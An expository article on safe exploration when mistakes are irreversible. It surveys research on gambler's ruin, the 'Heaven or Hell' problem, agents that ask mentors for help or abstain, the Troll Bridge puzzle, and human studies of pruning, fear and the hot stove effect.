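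### When the known option leads to ruin

A reserve is useful only if the gambler can build one. If even her safest option loses money, caution only delays ruin. In *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, Chen (2026) calculated the best strategy in both situations for a gambler who cares only about average payoffs and gives later payoffs less weight. The gambler knows all the odds, so neither action teaches her anything.

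In one example, a player repeatedly chooses between two actions. The safe action always gains one unit. The risky action gains 24 units with probability 0.65 and otherwise loses 30, for an average gain of 5.1. Despite the risky action's higher average, the player should choose the safe action until she has more than 30 units, because a single loss before then would ruin her. After that, she should choose the risky action.

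In another example, the safe action loses 16 units each time. The risky action gains 30 units with probability 0.4 and otherwise loses 50, for an average loss of 18. She should play safe while she is far from ruin and gamble when she has 16 units or fewer, because the safe action would then ruin her on the next step, while the gamble gives her a 40 per cent chance of continuing. In all 69 cases of this kind that Chen tested, gambling was the best choice for a player closest to ruin.

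The same logic applies when the known option can kill at any time. Suppose staying put gives someone 1 unit of reward a day but carries a 1 per cent chance of death each day. Even if she could otherwise live for 1,000 days, she can expect a total of only about 99 units. If she could escape to a safe place with the same daily reward, she should accept up to a 90 per cent chance of dying on the way. For the forager with a safe diet, even a 5 per cent risk of death was too high for a 50 per cent improvement.

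A reserve protects against ruin only if there is a limit to how much can be lost in one step. In Chen's first example, 31 units are enough to survive any single loss. An investor can often set such a limit by staking only part of her money. The forager can't build up a reserve against death, but she may be able to eat a tiny piece of the mushroom first. That protects her only if a tiny piece of a deadly mushroom would make her ill without killing her.

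## Can lethal steps be identified without taking them?

The forager could decide whether to eat the mushroom because she knew the odds that it would help her or kill her. A gambler can estimate such odds by playing each arm many times. But someone who eats mushrooms to find out which ones are deadly will die from the first deadly one, so she needs another source of information.

### Heaven or Hell

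*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls the basic difficulty the "Heaven or Hell" problem. A learner has two untried actions and cannot tell which one leads to high reward forever and which to low reward forever.

Suppose one of two doors leads permanently to heaven, which gives 1 point a round, and the other leads permanently to hell, which gives none. If the learner takes the left door with probability $p$, then over $T$ rounds it loses $(1-p)T$ points on average if heaven is on the left and $pT$ if heaven is on the right. These losses add up to $T$, so at least one of them is $T/2$ or more. Over 1,000 rounds, no strategy can guarantee an average loss below 500.

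More time doesn't help, because a learner that opens the wrong door loses every later round as well.

Having a familiar food to fall back on doesn't help either. Suppose the forager's usual diet is worth 1 a day, and a mushroom will either raise this to 2 or kill her. With 1,000 days left, she loses 1,000 whether she refuses a good mushroom or eats a deadly one.

These arguments rule out only a guarantee that holds in every possible world. If the learner has good reason to think heaven is probably on the left, it should go left. To get such a reason, it has to assume something about the world or learn what is behind the doors without opening them.

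### Why an agent that keeps trying everything destroys itself

A more modest goal is for the learner to eventually do as well as it can, whatever it has lost on the way. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that even this goal is dangerous if the learner must achieve it in every world a computer could simulate.

Researchers call the goal asymptotic optimality. Let $h_t$ be everything that has happened to the agent before time $t$. Let $V^\pi(h_t)$ be the average future reward it can expect from its policy $\pi$, with later rewards counting for less, and let $V^*(h_t)$ be the most that any policy could get from the same point. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such world,

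$$V^*(h_t) - V^\pi(h_t) \to 0$$

with probability 1. (The weak version requires only that the average of this gap over time shrinks to zero.) Because the comparison starts from the agent's current position, an agent that is stuck in hell counts as optimal, since no policy could do better from there.

Suppose the agent often reaches the edge of a cliff and has stopped stepping off. There is a possible world that matches everything it has seen, but in which the next step off brings the maximum reward forever. In that world, the agent would fall far short of the best policy every time it turned back from the edge. To be asymptotically optimal there, it has to step off again. If it survives, the same argument applies to the step after that.

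This argument relies on what Cohen and colleagues call the "No Heaven" assumption, that the real world doesn't let the agent stay close to the maximum reward forever. An agent that was already doing so would have nothing to gain from the cliff and could stop exploring. But the asymptotically optimal agents designed so far explore this much even if the assumption is false.

If each step off the cliff has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, an agent that keeps returning to the edge and stepping off is certain to be destroyed eventually.

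Cohen and colleagues call an event "inaccessible" once the agent no longer has recurring, recognisable chances to cause it. They prove that, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent. Such an agent can therefore escape destruction only if its destruction becomes inaccessible. They call an agent in that state "incapacitated", because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its power before it was unable to destroy itself. They accept that the word wouldn't suit a chess program, which never had that power.

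The theorem sets no date for any of this, and its conclusion depends on how much the guarantee covers. An agent that must do well in every computable world has to allow for worlds in which the laws of physics change tomorrow, so even after a thousand painful falls it can't be sure what the next one will do. A person who is confident that gravity will still work tomorrow doesn't need to test it by jumping off a cliff. One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, but it bothered him that he might be missing out.

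### The price of stopping

An agent can give up asymptotic optimality and explore only when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable world and weights each by its probability, works this way. It may decide that exploring is no longer worth the risk, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable.

But it may miss something good as a result. In one of their examples, a familiar action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another action gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a 50 per cent probability to this date never coming and 25 per cent to its having already come, with the remaining 25 per cent spread over later dates. Its discount factor is 0.9.

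The agent should try the new action at least once. Using the familiar action forever is worth 0.5 a step on average. Trying the new one immediately, and going back if it pays nothing, is worth

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.5875.$$

But suppose the agent tries the action at step 100 and still gets no reward. It then assigns a 102 in 103 chance to the action never giving one. Even if the other 1 in 103 chance meant that rewards would start immediately, another try would be worth only about 0.455, so the agent stops for good. If the action starts giving rewards at step 200, the agent will get half the reward it could have had from then on, without ever detecting the change.

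Stopping makes sense given what this agent believes, but its beliefs may be badly wrong. If unfamiliar mushrooms are harmless but the forager believes each has a 6 per cent chance of killing her, which is above her limit, she will eat none of them and never get evidence against her belief. If they are dangerous and she underestimates the risk, she may eat one that kills her before she learns of her mistake.

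Some researchers think an agent shouldn't put a single probability on such possibilities. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Azam and colleagues (2026) built a learner that can treat several possibilities as open and judge each action by its worst case. In a simple test, it had lower worst-case regret than ordinary learners. But a worst-case rule doesn't solve Heaven or Hell, because the two doors have the same worst case. If the learner also has a tolerable familiar option, it will never open either door.

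### Four ways out

Researchers have tried four kinds of assumption to get round the problem.

| Way out | What it assumes | Where the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable errors | The learner can always make up for a mistake later | A fatal car crash |
| Prior knowledge | The learner already knows which actions are lethal, or knows a safe way to behave | A place that nobody has studied |
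| Mentor | The learner can ask someone who acts safely | A danger that is new to the mentor too |
| Safe fallback | The learner can always decline to act without serious harm | A pilot in mid-flight |

The most common choice is to assume that every error is recoverable. Some models return the learner to its starting point after each attempt, and others assume that it can get from any state to any other. This assumption suits a learner in a simulator or a game. But many algorithms that rely on it keep exploring at random, and Kosoy (2019) points out in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that such algorithms eventually enter every trap they encounter. That is unacceptable for a spacecraft or a surgical robot, unless it can explore in a simulator that captures everything that matters about the real world.

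People can sometimes ensure that every mistake is recoverable. Cohen and colleagues give the example of parents, who try to arrange a child's surroundings so that exploring might lead to a broken arm but not a broken neck.

If the learner already knows exactly which actions are lethal, it has nothing left to learn about safety. Other methods require less prior knowledge. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that the learner starts with some safe policies. As long as its estimates stay within their margins of error, the learner always has at least these policies to choose from. This doesn't explain how anyone found out that the starting policies were safe.

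### Learning from a mentor

A learner can solve Heaven or Hell immediately by asking a mentor who knows where each door leads and following her through the left one. Deciding when to ask is harder, because a learner that always asks is safe but never becomes independent.

Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee, which leaves all its exploring to a mentor. The more it expects to learn from watching her, the more likely it is to hand over control. It starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it can't keep learning substantial amounts forever, and its probability of handing over control falls to zero. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position.

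The test of Mentee used a ten-by-ten grid where each square had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap and a 20 per cent chance of containing a reward dispenser. An agent that fell into a trap got −30 points on every later step, while a dispenser gave 1 point 75 per cent of the time. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee did better on average than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It also did better than its mentor, because it could deliberately return to the dispensers. Mentee asked the mentor for help on about 7 per cent of steps.

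Mentee is safe only when it explores, so it can still enter a trap while exploiting if it wrongly expects a reward there. The guarantee also has the same weakness as asymptotic optimality, because a Mentee that has fallen into hell needs to do only as well as its mentor would do there.

A mentor could instead watch the learner and block dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues think this is better if she can recognise the danger in time, since it interferes less. But she may have avoided some dangerous actions only because they were too complicated or strange for her to think of. She might then fail to stop a learner that tried them, whereas a learner that explored only by watching her would not learn them from her.

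Kosoy's method compares the learner with the best policy from the beginning, so falling into a trap counts as a failure. It assumes that a mentor is available who never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of choosing the best action. The learner keeps a list of hypotheses about how the world works and how the mentor behaves. It takes an action itself only if the mentor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. Otherwise, it asks the mentor to act and watches what happens. As long as the true hypothesis is still on the list, any action the learner takes itself is one the mentor might take, and is therefore safe.

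This lets the learner become much better than its mentor. The mentor might choose the best action only one time in twenty, as long as her other choices do no lasting damage. The learner also needs to ask her few questions. If the horizon is 10,000 times longer, Kosoy's limit on total regret is 1,000 times larger, while the number of questions grows only about tenfold. But the proof covers only a finite number of hypotheses, states and actions, and the limit on regret rises with the number of hypotheses.

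### Asking only in unfamiliar situations

A real learner may never see exactly the same situation twice, so it has to judge whether a new situation is similar enough to an old one. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies this problem for a learner whose only aim is to avoid catastrophe.

Bandit theory usually counts a learner as successful if its average loss per round shrinks to zero. That standard is too weak here, because small risks add up over many rounds. The researchers therefore require the learner's total chance of catastrophe to approach the mentor's as the number of rounds grows.

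"Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help" proves that for any learner that asks a mentor for help on a shrinking share of rounds, there is a world in which the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never does. A learner can ask this rarely and still be nearly certain to avoid catastrophe if the mentor follows a rule from a known family that is simple enough to learn from examples.

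The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this to a learner whose goals also include high reward. The learner has no prior knowledge of the world and can't start again after a mistake. When it asks for help, the mentor shows what she would do in the current state.

Each state is a point in a space with $n$ dimensions, such as the size and density of a spot on an X-ray. The paper's main assumption is "local generalisation", which means that advice for one state remains nearly as good in a similar state. If $\mu(s,a)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $m(s)$ is the mentor's action there, then

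$$|\mu(s, m(s)) - \mu(s, m(s'))| \leq L\,\|s - s'\|.$$

The left side is the difference made by following her advice for $s'$ when the learner is in $s$. The right side is the distance between the two states times a constant $L$. If she recommends a treatment for a 3-millimetre spot, the same treatment should be almost as safe for an otherwise similar spot of 3.1 millimetres.

The learner works as follows:

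1. It chooses an action using an ordinary learning algorithm that ignores catastrophe.
2. It finds the most similar earlier state in which it asked for help because the state was unfamiliar, and in which the mentor took that same action.
3. If that state is close enough, it goes ahead. Otherwise, it asks the mentor and copies her.

It also asks at random from time to time, to train the ordinary algorithm.

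The main theorem is that total regret and the number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of rounds. Leaving out constants and logarithms, both are at most about

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}.$$

The regret bound comes from multiplying a small probability by a large loss. The learner's total chance of ending up somewhere worse than the mentor would is at most about $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, and it can then lose up to 1 point in each of the $T$ rounds.

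With many dimensions, the learner needs a very long time to become independent. The table gives the formula's value as a share of all rounds. These figures illustrate how the bound grows and don't predict how often a particular learner would ask.

| Dimensions | Share for a million rounds | Rounds needed to bring the share down to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10 thousand |
| 2 | 10% | 1 million |
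| 5 | 32% | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 53% | 10 billion trillion |

The learner needs advice near every state it might visit. If it halves the distance over which it relies on old advice, it needs about twice as much advice when the state space has one dimension, but about 1,000 times as much when it has ten.

The learner must also measure similarity perfectly. If the danger rises sharply once a spot is larger than 3 millimetres, a measure based only on size will treat spots just below and just above that threshold as alike. Mushrooms pose the same problem, because a deadly one can look almost identical to an edible one. Although the learner doesn't need to know $L$, it must recognise every unfamiliar situation, which Plaut and colleagues say remains a major open problem.

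The learner is also only guaranteed to do nearly as well as its mentor. Kosoy's learner can approach the best possible policy even with a mediocre mentor, but only if the world is finite.

### Learning by abstaining

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies a learner that has no one to ask but can always decline to act. In each round, it sees a situation and either abstains or commits to following a policy it learned earlier. Abstaining gives a reward of 0 and doesn't reveal what reward committing would have given. Committing gives a reward of at most 1, but the possible loss is unlimited.

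The learner knows that this policy works in one familiar situation and that the payoff from committing changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between situations. So committing can't be disastrous in a situation close to the familiar one, but it might be in a distant one.

Liaw and Plaut prove that such a learner must be cautious. Suppose $L$ is 1 and the payoff from committing is 1 minus the distance from the familiar situation. The distance is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the average distance, so the average is infinite. So a learner that always commits in the first round, as many bandit algorithms do to try every arm, has an infinite expected loss, although half the time it would lose only 1 point. Waiting a fixed number of rounds before committing blindly doesn't help.

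They also prove that caution isn't always enough. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds and every situation is 1,000 units away from the familiar one. Committing might gain 1 point every time, or it might lose 999. A learner that never commits may miss out on 1,000 points, but one that commits even once may lose 999. As in Heaven or Hell, no strategy can guarantee a small loss.

One solution is to define a trusted region around the familiar situation and divide it into small cells. The learner commits in each cell until the results show that committing there is harmful, then abstains there permanently. It always abstains outside the region.

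The radius of the region is $\ln T$, so it grows slowly with the horizon and is about 14 for a million rounds. With $L$ equal to 1, the learner can lose at most about 14 points by committing once inside the region, which is small compared with what it could gain over a million rounds.

Leaving out constants, the main theorem limits expected regret to

$$T^{(n+1)/(n+2)}(\ln T)^{n+1} + T\,P(\text{distance} \geq \ln T).$$

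The first term accounts for losses from testing the cells, and the second for good opportunities that the learner misses outside the region. If new situations always come from the same distribution, both terms become negligible compared with $T$ as $T$ grows.

The long-run result can take a very large number of rounds to become informative. In one dimension, the first term is about 1.9 million for a million rounds, although a learner that never committed would lose at most 1 million. The term doesn't fall below $T$ until there are about 25 million rounds. Abstaining can also cause large losses. With the distances in the example above, one situation in eight lies outside the region when there are a million rounds.

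The method works because harm increases gradually with distance. The forager relies on a similar assumption when she eats a tiny piece of the mushroom first. If the payoff drops suddenly, as it does at the edge of a cliff, the learner can infer little about the next step from good results nearby. The learner also needs to know $L$ in advance, and how noisy the payoffs are.

The model also doesn't include death. The learner can make up for any loss if the horizon is long enough. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge this and suggest studying traps that the learner can never leave.

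Finally, the method assumes that abstaining is always safe. This assumption is similar to the summary's claim that exploitation is safe, and it fails for the same reasons. For example, a patient may die of a disease because the doctor declined to try a new treatment.

### Troll Bridge

In a puzzle called Troll Bridge, exploring causes the disaster. A traveller can stay on her side of a river, which is worth 0.5, or cross a bridge, which is worth 1. If she crosses to explore, a troll blows up the bridge and she gets 0.

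Imagine a learner that faces a new bridge every day. On 1 per cent of days, it crosses as an experiment. On the others, it does whatever has the higher estimated value. If it starts by estimating that crossing is worth 0.4, it will stay put on ordinary days and cross only as an experiment, and the bridge will blow up every time. After 10,000 days, it will have seen about 100 explosions and no safe crossings, though it could have crossed safely on any ordinary day.

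If the learner's first estimate is 0.6, it will cross every day. The bridge will blow up on the 1 per cent of days when the learner is experimenting, but crossing will still yield about 0.99 on average, so the learner will keep crossing. The same amount of exploration leads the two learners to opposite conclusions.

An experiment normally shows what an action does because the reason for taking the action doesn't affect the result. The troll is an exception because it reacts to the reason. People can also react to the reason, though more mildly. If a manager leaves cash on a desk to test an employee's honesty, and the employee realises it, the test damages their relationship rather than the cash itself.

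*Troll Bridge*, an essay on results by the researcher Sam Eisenstat, and *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* both treat this version as a side issue. A learner that gets burned every time it puts its hand in a fire is right to stop. The main version is about agents that reason logically. In it, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for any "dumb reason", which includes faulty logic as well as random exploration.

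Such an agent can reason itself out of crossing. Suppose it has proved that crossing leads to disaster, but it crosses anyway. Since it normally chooses the action with the best expected result, it must be exploring or its logic must be faulty. In either case, the troll blows up the bridge. By reasoning this way, the agent proves that if it can prove that crossing leads to disaster, then crossing does lead to disaster. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, it can therefore also prove that crossing leads to disaster. So it does not cross, even if it would lose only a millionth of a point in the explosion and gain 10 points by crossing safely.

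A mentor could help the learner that only keeps records. If the learner saw her cross safely, it could raise its estimate above 0.5 and then cross because crossing looked best, so the troll would leave the bridge alone. The logical agent's problem is harder to fix because more evidence doesn't remove it. According to the essay, one kind of logical learner might cross safely for a long time, then discover the proof and never deliberately cross again.

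## How are options ruled out before anyone tries them?

A forager doesn't pick her next mushroom at random from everything that grows in the forest. She has already passed over the ones that smell foul and the ones her parents warned her about. Her risk of dying depends on how well she has pruned her options as well as on how many mushrooms are deadly. (Pruning means removing options from consideration before trying or fully evaluating them.)

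Suppose 100 unfamiliar foods grow near a village, and 10 of them are lethal. The villagers have a filter, such as a rule about smell or colour, that rejects nine of the lethal foods and 20 of the 90 harmless ones. Nine of the harmless foods are better than the villagers' usual diet, and the filter rejects two of these.

| | Lethal | Harmless | Harmless and better than the usual diet | Risk of death from one food |
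|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 foods | 10 | 90 | 9 | 10% |
| The 71 that pass | 1 | 70 | 7 | 1.4% |
| The 29 that fail | 9 | 20 | 2 | 31% |

A villager who tries ten foods has a 14 per cent chance of dying if she uses the filter and a 67 per cent chance if she doesn't.

The filter also affects whether she should explore at all. With a long future ahead of her, she should try a food only if $q\Delta > ds$, the rule for a step that may be lethal. A better food would have to more than double the value of her life to justify the risk if she had no filter, but the filter lowers the required improvement to 15 per cent.

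Exploring can therefore look safe because people have already ruled out the worst options. Someone who counted only the foods that villagers tried would put the risk of an unknown food at 1.4 per cent, when the true figure is 10 per cent. A traveller who copied the villagers by tasting new foods, but didn't know their rule, would face the higher risk.

In return for this safety, the villagers give up 20 harmless foods, including two that would have improved their diet. They are unlikely to notice, because nothing happens when the rule excludes a good food. They do learn of the mistake when the rule allows a lethal food and somebody dies, so if they change the rule only after accidents, they will keep making it stricter.

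### Instinct and teaching

Animals inherit some filters. *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2026) describes the fear of new things as a low starting estimate of their value. Suppose an animal rates its usual food at 0.6 and every unknown food at 0.2. It will leave unknown foods alone until its usual food becomes scarce enough to be worth less than 0.2. The animal becomes less cautious in this way when it gets hungry, even though it has learned nothing about the new foods.

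Real animals often approach a new object, retreat and approach again, which a single fixed estimate can't explain. Mahajan and Seymour describe a proposal that animals combine several estimates and give more weight to the pessimistic ones when they feel threatened. In a model of mice exploring an unfamiliar object, Shen and Dayan reproduced individual differences, from brave to timid behaviour, by varying the animals' prior beliefs about danger and how much weight they gave to the worst outcomes.

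People also learn from others what to avoid. Vanessa Kosoy, who formalises this idea in her work on learning from a mentor, points out that parents teach children that hot stoves are dangerous, and that adults can draw on knowledge that civilisation has built up. This knowledge guides them toward safe exploration. For example, a cook can experiment with spices without having to discover for herself that hemlock is poisonous.

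Kosoy accepts that this only pushes the question back a step, because somebody had to learn these things first. Part of Kosoy's answer is that humanity as a whole has been fairly safe, since for most of history one person's mistake could not easily do irreparable damage to everyone.

Teaching can preserve mistakes as well as knowledge. If parents tell their children never to eat red berries, and the children obey and tell their own children the same, the rule may last for centuries whether or not the berries are poisonous, because nobody who follows it will eat one and find out.

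### Options that never come to mind

People also don't consider most of the things they could do. In *How We Know What Not To Think* (2019), a review of research on this, the cognitive scientists Jonathan Phillips, Adam Morris and Fiery Cushman concluded that the actions people consider by default are those that are both likely and generally valuable. For example, someone deciding what to have for dinner may think of five dishes without first having to consider and reject things she can't eat.

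This saves a lot of effort, but an action that is usually bad can sometimes be the right one. Someone who has locked herself out will probably think of the spare key and the locksmith. She may be slower to think of breaking a window, even if she has left a pan on the stove. Unlike a villager who turns down a red berry, she doesn't know she is ruling out an option.

### Imagining the result

When an option comes to mind, people can imagine what would happen if they took it. This lets them reject a dangerous option, such as stepping off a cliff, without trying it. *Model-based aversive learning in humans is supported by preferential task state reactivation* describes an experiment in which researchers recorded people's brain activity while they planned in a setting where they could be harmed. Activity associated with the outcome they were about to choose tended to reappear as they planned.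 This suggests that people call likely outcomes to mind before acting, though it doesn't show how accurate their predictions are.

Imagining an outcome helps only if the person understands how the world works. A forager who thinks that cooking destroys every poison will imagine a pleasant meal and may die from eating it.

Imagination is also slow. A chess player has about 30 possible moves, and her opponent has about 30 replies to each. Looking ahead two moves by each player means considering about $30^4$, or 810,000, sequences, so she has to prune moves even in her imagination.

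### Pruning that cannot lose the best option

Some pruning is completely safe. The best-known example is alpha–beta search, which chess programs use. Suppose a player can choose move A or B, and her opponent then picks the reply that is worst for her.

| Her move | Opponent's reply | Value to her |
|---|---|---|
| A | First | 3 |
| A | Second | 5 |
| B | First | 2 |
| B | Second | Not examined |

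After A, the opponent will choose the first reply, so A is worth 3 to the player. She then looks at B and finds a reply that leaves her with 2. She can stop there, because her opponent won't choose the second reply if it leaves her with more than 2. B is therefore worth at most 2, so she should choose A.

With 30 moves at each turn and four turns to consider, this method can at best reduce the number of final positions from 810,000 to 1,799, if she happens to examine the strongest moves first. It always gives the same answer as a full search.

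The method is safe because it rules out a move only after proving that the move can't be the best one. People can do this in other situations if they know the most that an option could be worth. Suppose someone has a plan that earns 50 pence. A second plan starts by losing 140 pence and leaves her one more move, which could gain at most 140. The second plan can't earn more than zero, so she can drop it. With two more moves, it might earn up to 140, and she would have to think further before ruling it out.

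A simpler rule is to drop any plan that starts with a large loss. This takes much less thought and needs no proof, but it can discard the best plan.

### An experiment on planning through losses

Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, tested whether people use this simpler rule. Forty-six volunteers moved between six boxes on a screen. Each box had two exits, and each exit led to a fixed box and won or lost the volunteer a fixed amount of money. Once the volunteers had learned the layout, the researchers started them in a random box and asked them to earn as much as possible in two to eight moves. Eight moves allowed 256 possible sequences.

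Most exits led to a gain of 140 pence, a gain of 20 or a loss of 20. Three led to a large loss of 70, 100 or 140 pence, depending on the group. The table shows the two routes that mattered most for someone who started from one particular box and had three moves.

| Size of the large loss | Route without the large loss | Route through the large loss |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | −20 − 20 + 20 = −20 | −140 − 20 + 140 = −20 |
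| 100 | −20 − 20 + 20 = −20 | −100 − 20 + 140 = +20 |
| 70 | −20 − 20 + 20 = −20 | −70 − 20 + 140 = +50 |

Avoiding the large loss never cost money in the 140 group, because another sequence was always just as good, but it could in the other two groups.

People reliably took the route that avoided a large loss of 140. When the loss was 70 and they had only three moves to plan, they could accept it to reach the gain behind it. But when the same three moves came at the end of a five-move sequence, they tended to avoid the loss and missed the gain.

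The researchers couldn't see which sequences people had imagined, so they inferred them from the choices people made. In their model, a person thinks through a sequence one step at a time and may stop at any point, treating everything after that as worth zero. The model has one probability of stopping after a large loss and another of stopping after any other result.

Suppose someone stops with probability $\gamma$ after the loss of 70 and otherwise always thinks to the end. The remaining two moves are worth $-20 + 140 = 120$, so she values the route at

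$$-70 + (1-\gamma) \times 120.$$

If she never stops, this gives the correct value of 50. If she stops 60 per cent of the time, it gives −22. Avoiding the loss gives −20, which is slightly better, so she chooses that route and gets 70 pence less than she could have.

By the model's estimates, 40 of the 46 people were more likely to stop thinking after a large loss than after other results. They included 26 of the 31 people in the groups where stopping could cost them money. The estimated tendency to stop was no lower in those groups than in the others. The best version of the model matched 91 per cent of choices, compared with 77 per cent for a model in which people always thought to the end.

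How often people stopped is less certain. In *A comparison of ‘pruning’ during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals* (2022), Faulkner, Huys and colleagues repeated the task with 61 people and a large loss of 140. They report that healthy people stopped about 60 per cent of the time after a large loss, slightly more than in the original study. In this version, though, people gave up nothing by avoiding the loss.

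What looks like pruning may simply be a dislike of losing money. If a loss of 100 feels like a loss of 240, people will avoid it even after thinking the whole sequence through. Huys and colleagues allowed for this and still found pruning, but their estimates of how people weighed losses differed between studies. In the original experiment, people seemed to give the large loss about 1.4 times as much weight as an equal gain. In the repeat, they seemed to give the large gain about three times as much weight as the loss. Faulkner and colleagues acknowledge that pruning is hard to separate from a taste for risk in this task.

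The basic finding has held up better. Roiser, who worked on both studies, reports that in a later brain-imaging experiment every participant planned worse when the best sequence involved accepting a large loss. *Computational Mechanisms Underlying Multi-Step Planning Deficits in Methamphetamine Use Disorder* used a loss of 70, which makes pruning a disadvantage, and again found that a model with pruning fitted best. An apparent link with mood has not held up. In the original study, healthy people with more symptoms of depression pruned more, but Faulkner and colleagues found no difference between depressed and healthy people.

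The original experiment also shows how generally good options can mislead people. Moving into one box meant losing 20 but usually led to the gain of 140. With only one move left, people could not reach that gain, and they could gain 20 by taking the other exit. They still moved into the first box about 40 per cent of the time.

### Reflex or sensible economy?

Huys and colleagues think pruning after a loss is a reflex. They compare it to pigeons that keep pecking a light that signals food, even when every peck cancels the food. Their main evidence is that people seemed to prune just as much when it cost them money.

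Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019) argue in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* that ruling out options before trying them is a sensible way to save effort. In their model, a person thinks further about a possible sequence of actions only if doing so is likely to improve her decision enough to justify the time.

Suppose someone's best plan so far earns 50 pence, and another branch will turn out to be worth either 0 or 60, with equal chances. Thinking the branch through improves their result by 10 pence half the time, or by 5 on average. If the same branch started with an extra loss of 70, it would be worth either −70 or −10. More thought couldn't change their choice, so they should stop thinking about it. In this model, people prune after large losses without needing a special reflex.

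The two papers interpret the same data differently. People avoided the best sequence most often when it contained a loss of 140, and less often when the loss was 100 or 70. Sezener and colleagues take this to mean that people prune less when pruning would make them miss the best plan. Huys and colleagues had already argued that a smaller loss is also less unpleasant, so people would accept it more often even if they pruned just as much.

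Changing the size of the loss can't easily settle this, because it also changes how much people give up by pruning. A better test would keep the loss at 70 and vary the gain that follows it. If pruning is a reflex, people should stop thinking ahead at the loss equally often, whatever the gain. If pruning is a way to save effort, they should stop less often once they have learned that large gains tend to follow.

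People also prune unlikely branches. In *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting*, participants steered a spaceship and could take actions with one likely outcome and two less likely ones. They saved effort by ignoring the unlikely outcomes. This works well enough when an unlikely outcome means losing a few points, but it is dangerous for a forager, which could die from one.

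### A separate system for fear

Filters that protect against harm also slow down learning. Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the "safety-efficiency dilemma" in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, and suggest that animals deal with it by having a separate fear system.

Most learning models add rewards and punishments together, so a large reward can cancel out what the learner learned from an injury. Mahajan and colleagues model a learner with two sets of estimates. One comes from an ordinary learning system that combines rewards and punishments. The other comes from a fear system that learns only about punishments and pushes the learner to withdraw. A weight $\omega$ between 0 and 1 determines how much influence the fear system has. The learner ignores the fear system when $\omega$ is 0 and follows only the fear system when $\omega$ is 1.

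The first test used a simulated grid with a reward of 1 at the goal and a penalty of 0.1 for each painful square. The learner made 1,000 attempts to reach the goal. With $\omega$ fixed at 0.5, it accumulated less pain than a learner without fear but took more steps. With $\omega$ fixed at 0.9, it did badly on both measures. It was so cautious that it had trouble finding the goal, and because an attempt ended only when it got there, it kept entering painful squares.

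The best compromise was to let the weight vary with uncertainty. The learner kept a running average of how far its results differed from its predictions, and gave fear more influence when this average was high. It was therefore cautious at first and became bolder as it learned. It received almost as little pain as the learner with $\omega$ fixed at 0.5 and needed far fewer steps.

Another simulation placed learners with different levels of constant fear in a T-shaped maze. The left arm held a reward of 0.1 and the right arm a reward of 1, but reaching the right arm meant crossing painful squares that subtracted at least 0.5 in total. Because later rewards counted for less, the right arm was only slightly better. A learner without fear went to each side about equally often. As constant fear increased, the learner went right less often and learned less about the reward there, much as people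 who stop planning at a large loss miss what comes after it.

The researchers then tested 28 people in virtual reality. In each of 240 trials, a jellyfish appeared, and the participant had to touch it or pull her hand away. The wrong choice was more likely to lead to an electric shock. For two of the four kinds of jellyfish, the chance of a shock in the first half of the experiment was 50 per cent whatever she did. In the second half, the right choice avoided the shock 80 per cent of the time. If fear depends on uncertainty, people should have withdrawn too readily in the first half and less so in the second.

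The human evidence is weak. People learned the task, receiving an average of 89 shocks compared with the 120 expected from guessing, but direct measures of their choices and reaction times showed no significant effect. A model in which fear varied with uncertainty fit the data better than one with constant fear. But uncertainty only fell during the experiment, so fear that faded with time might have produced a similar pattern. Mahajan and colleagues say a stricter test would also include jellyfish that became less predictable. They also accept that a single learning system more sensitive to punishment could behave in much the same way.

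Surprise is also a poor guide to rare disasters. Someone whose caution depends on recent surprises will become less and less afraid of a machine that rarely fails, even if a failure would be disastrous.

### The hot stove effect

A person's own experience can also act as a filter. Mark Twain wrote that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but will never sit on a cold one either. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named the "hot stove effect" after this idea. They use it to explain why people and organisations can seem to dislike risk and change even if they don't.

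Suppose 1,000 diners each have a favourite restaurant worth 7, and a new one opens. Its meals are equally likely to be worth 6 or 10, so it averages 8, more than the favourite. Each diner tries it once and goes back only if her average meal there is above 7.

Half of the diners get a meal worth 6 and never return. The other half get a 10 and go back, and half of these get a 6 the second time, which lowers their average to 8. After two rounds, 500 diners think the restaurant is worth 6, 250 think it is worth 8, and 250 think it is worth 10. Their average estimate is 7.5, which is below the true average of 8 even though they all judged each meal correctly.

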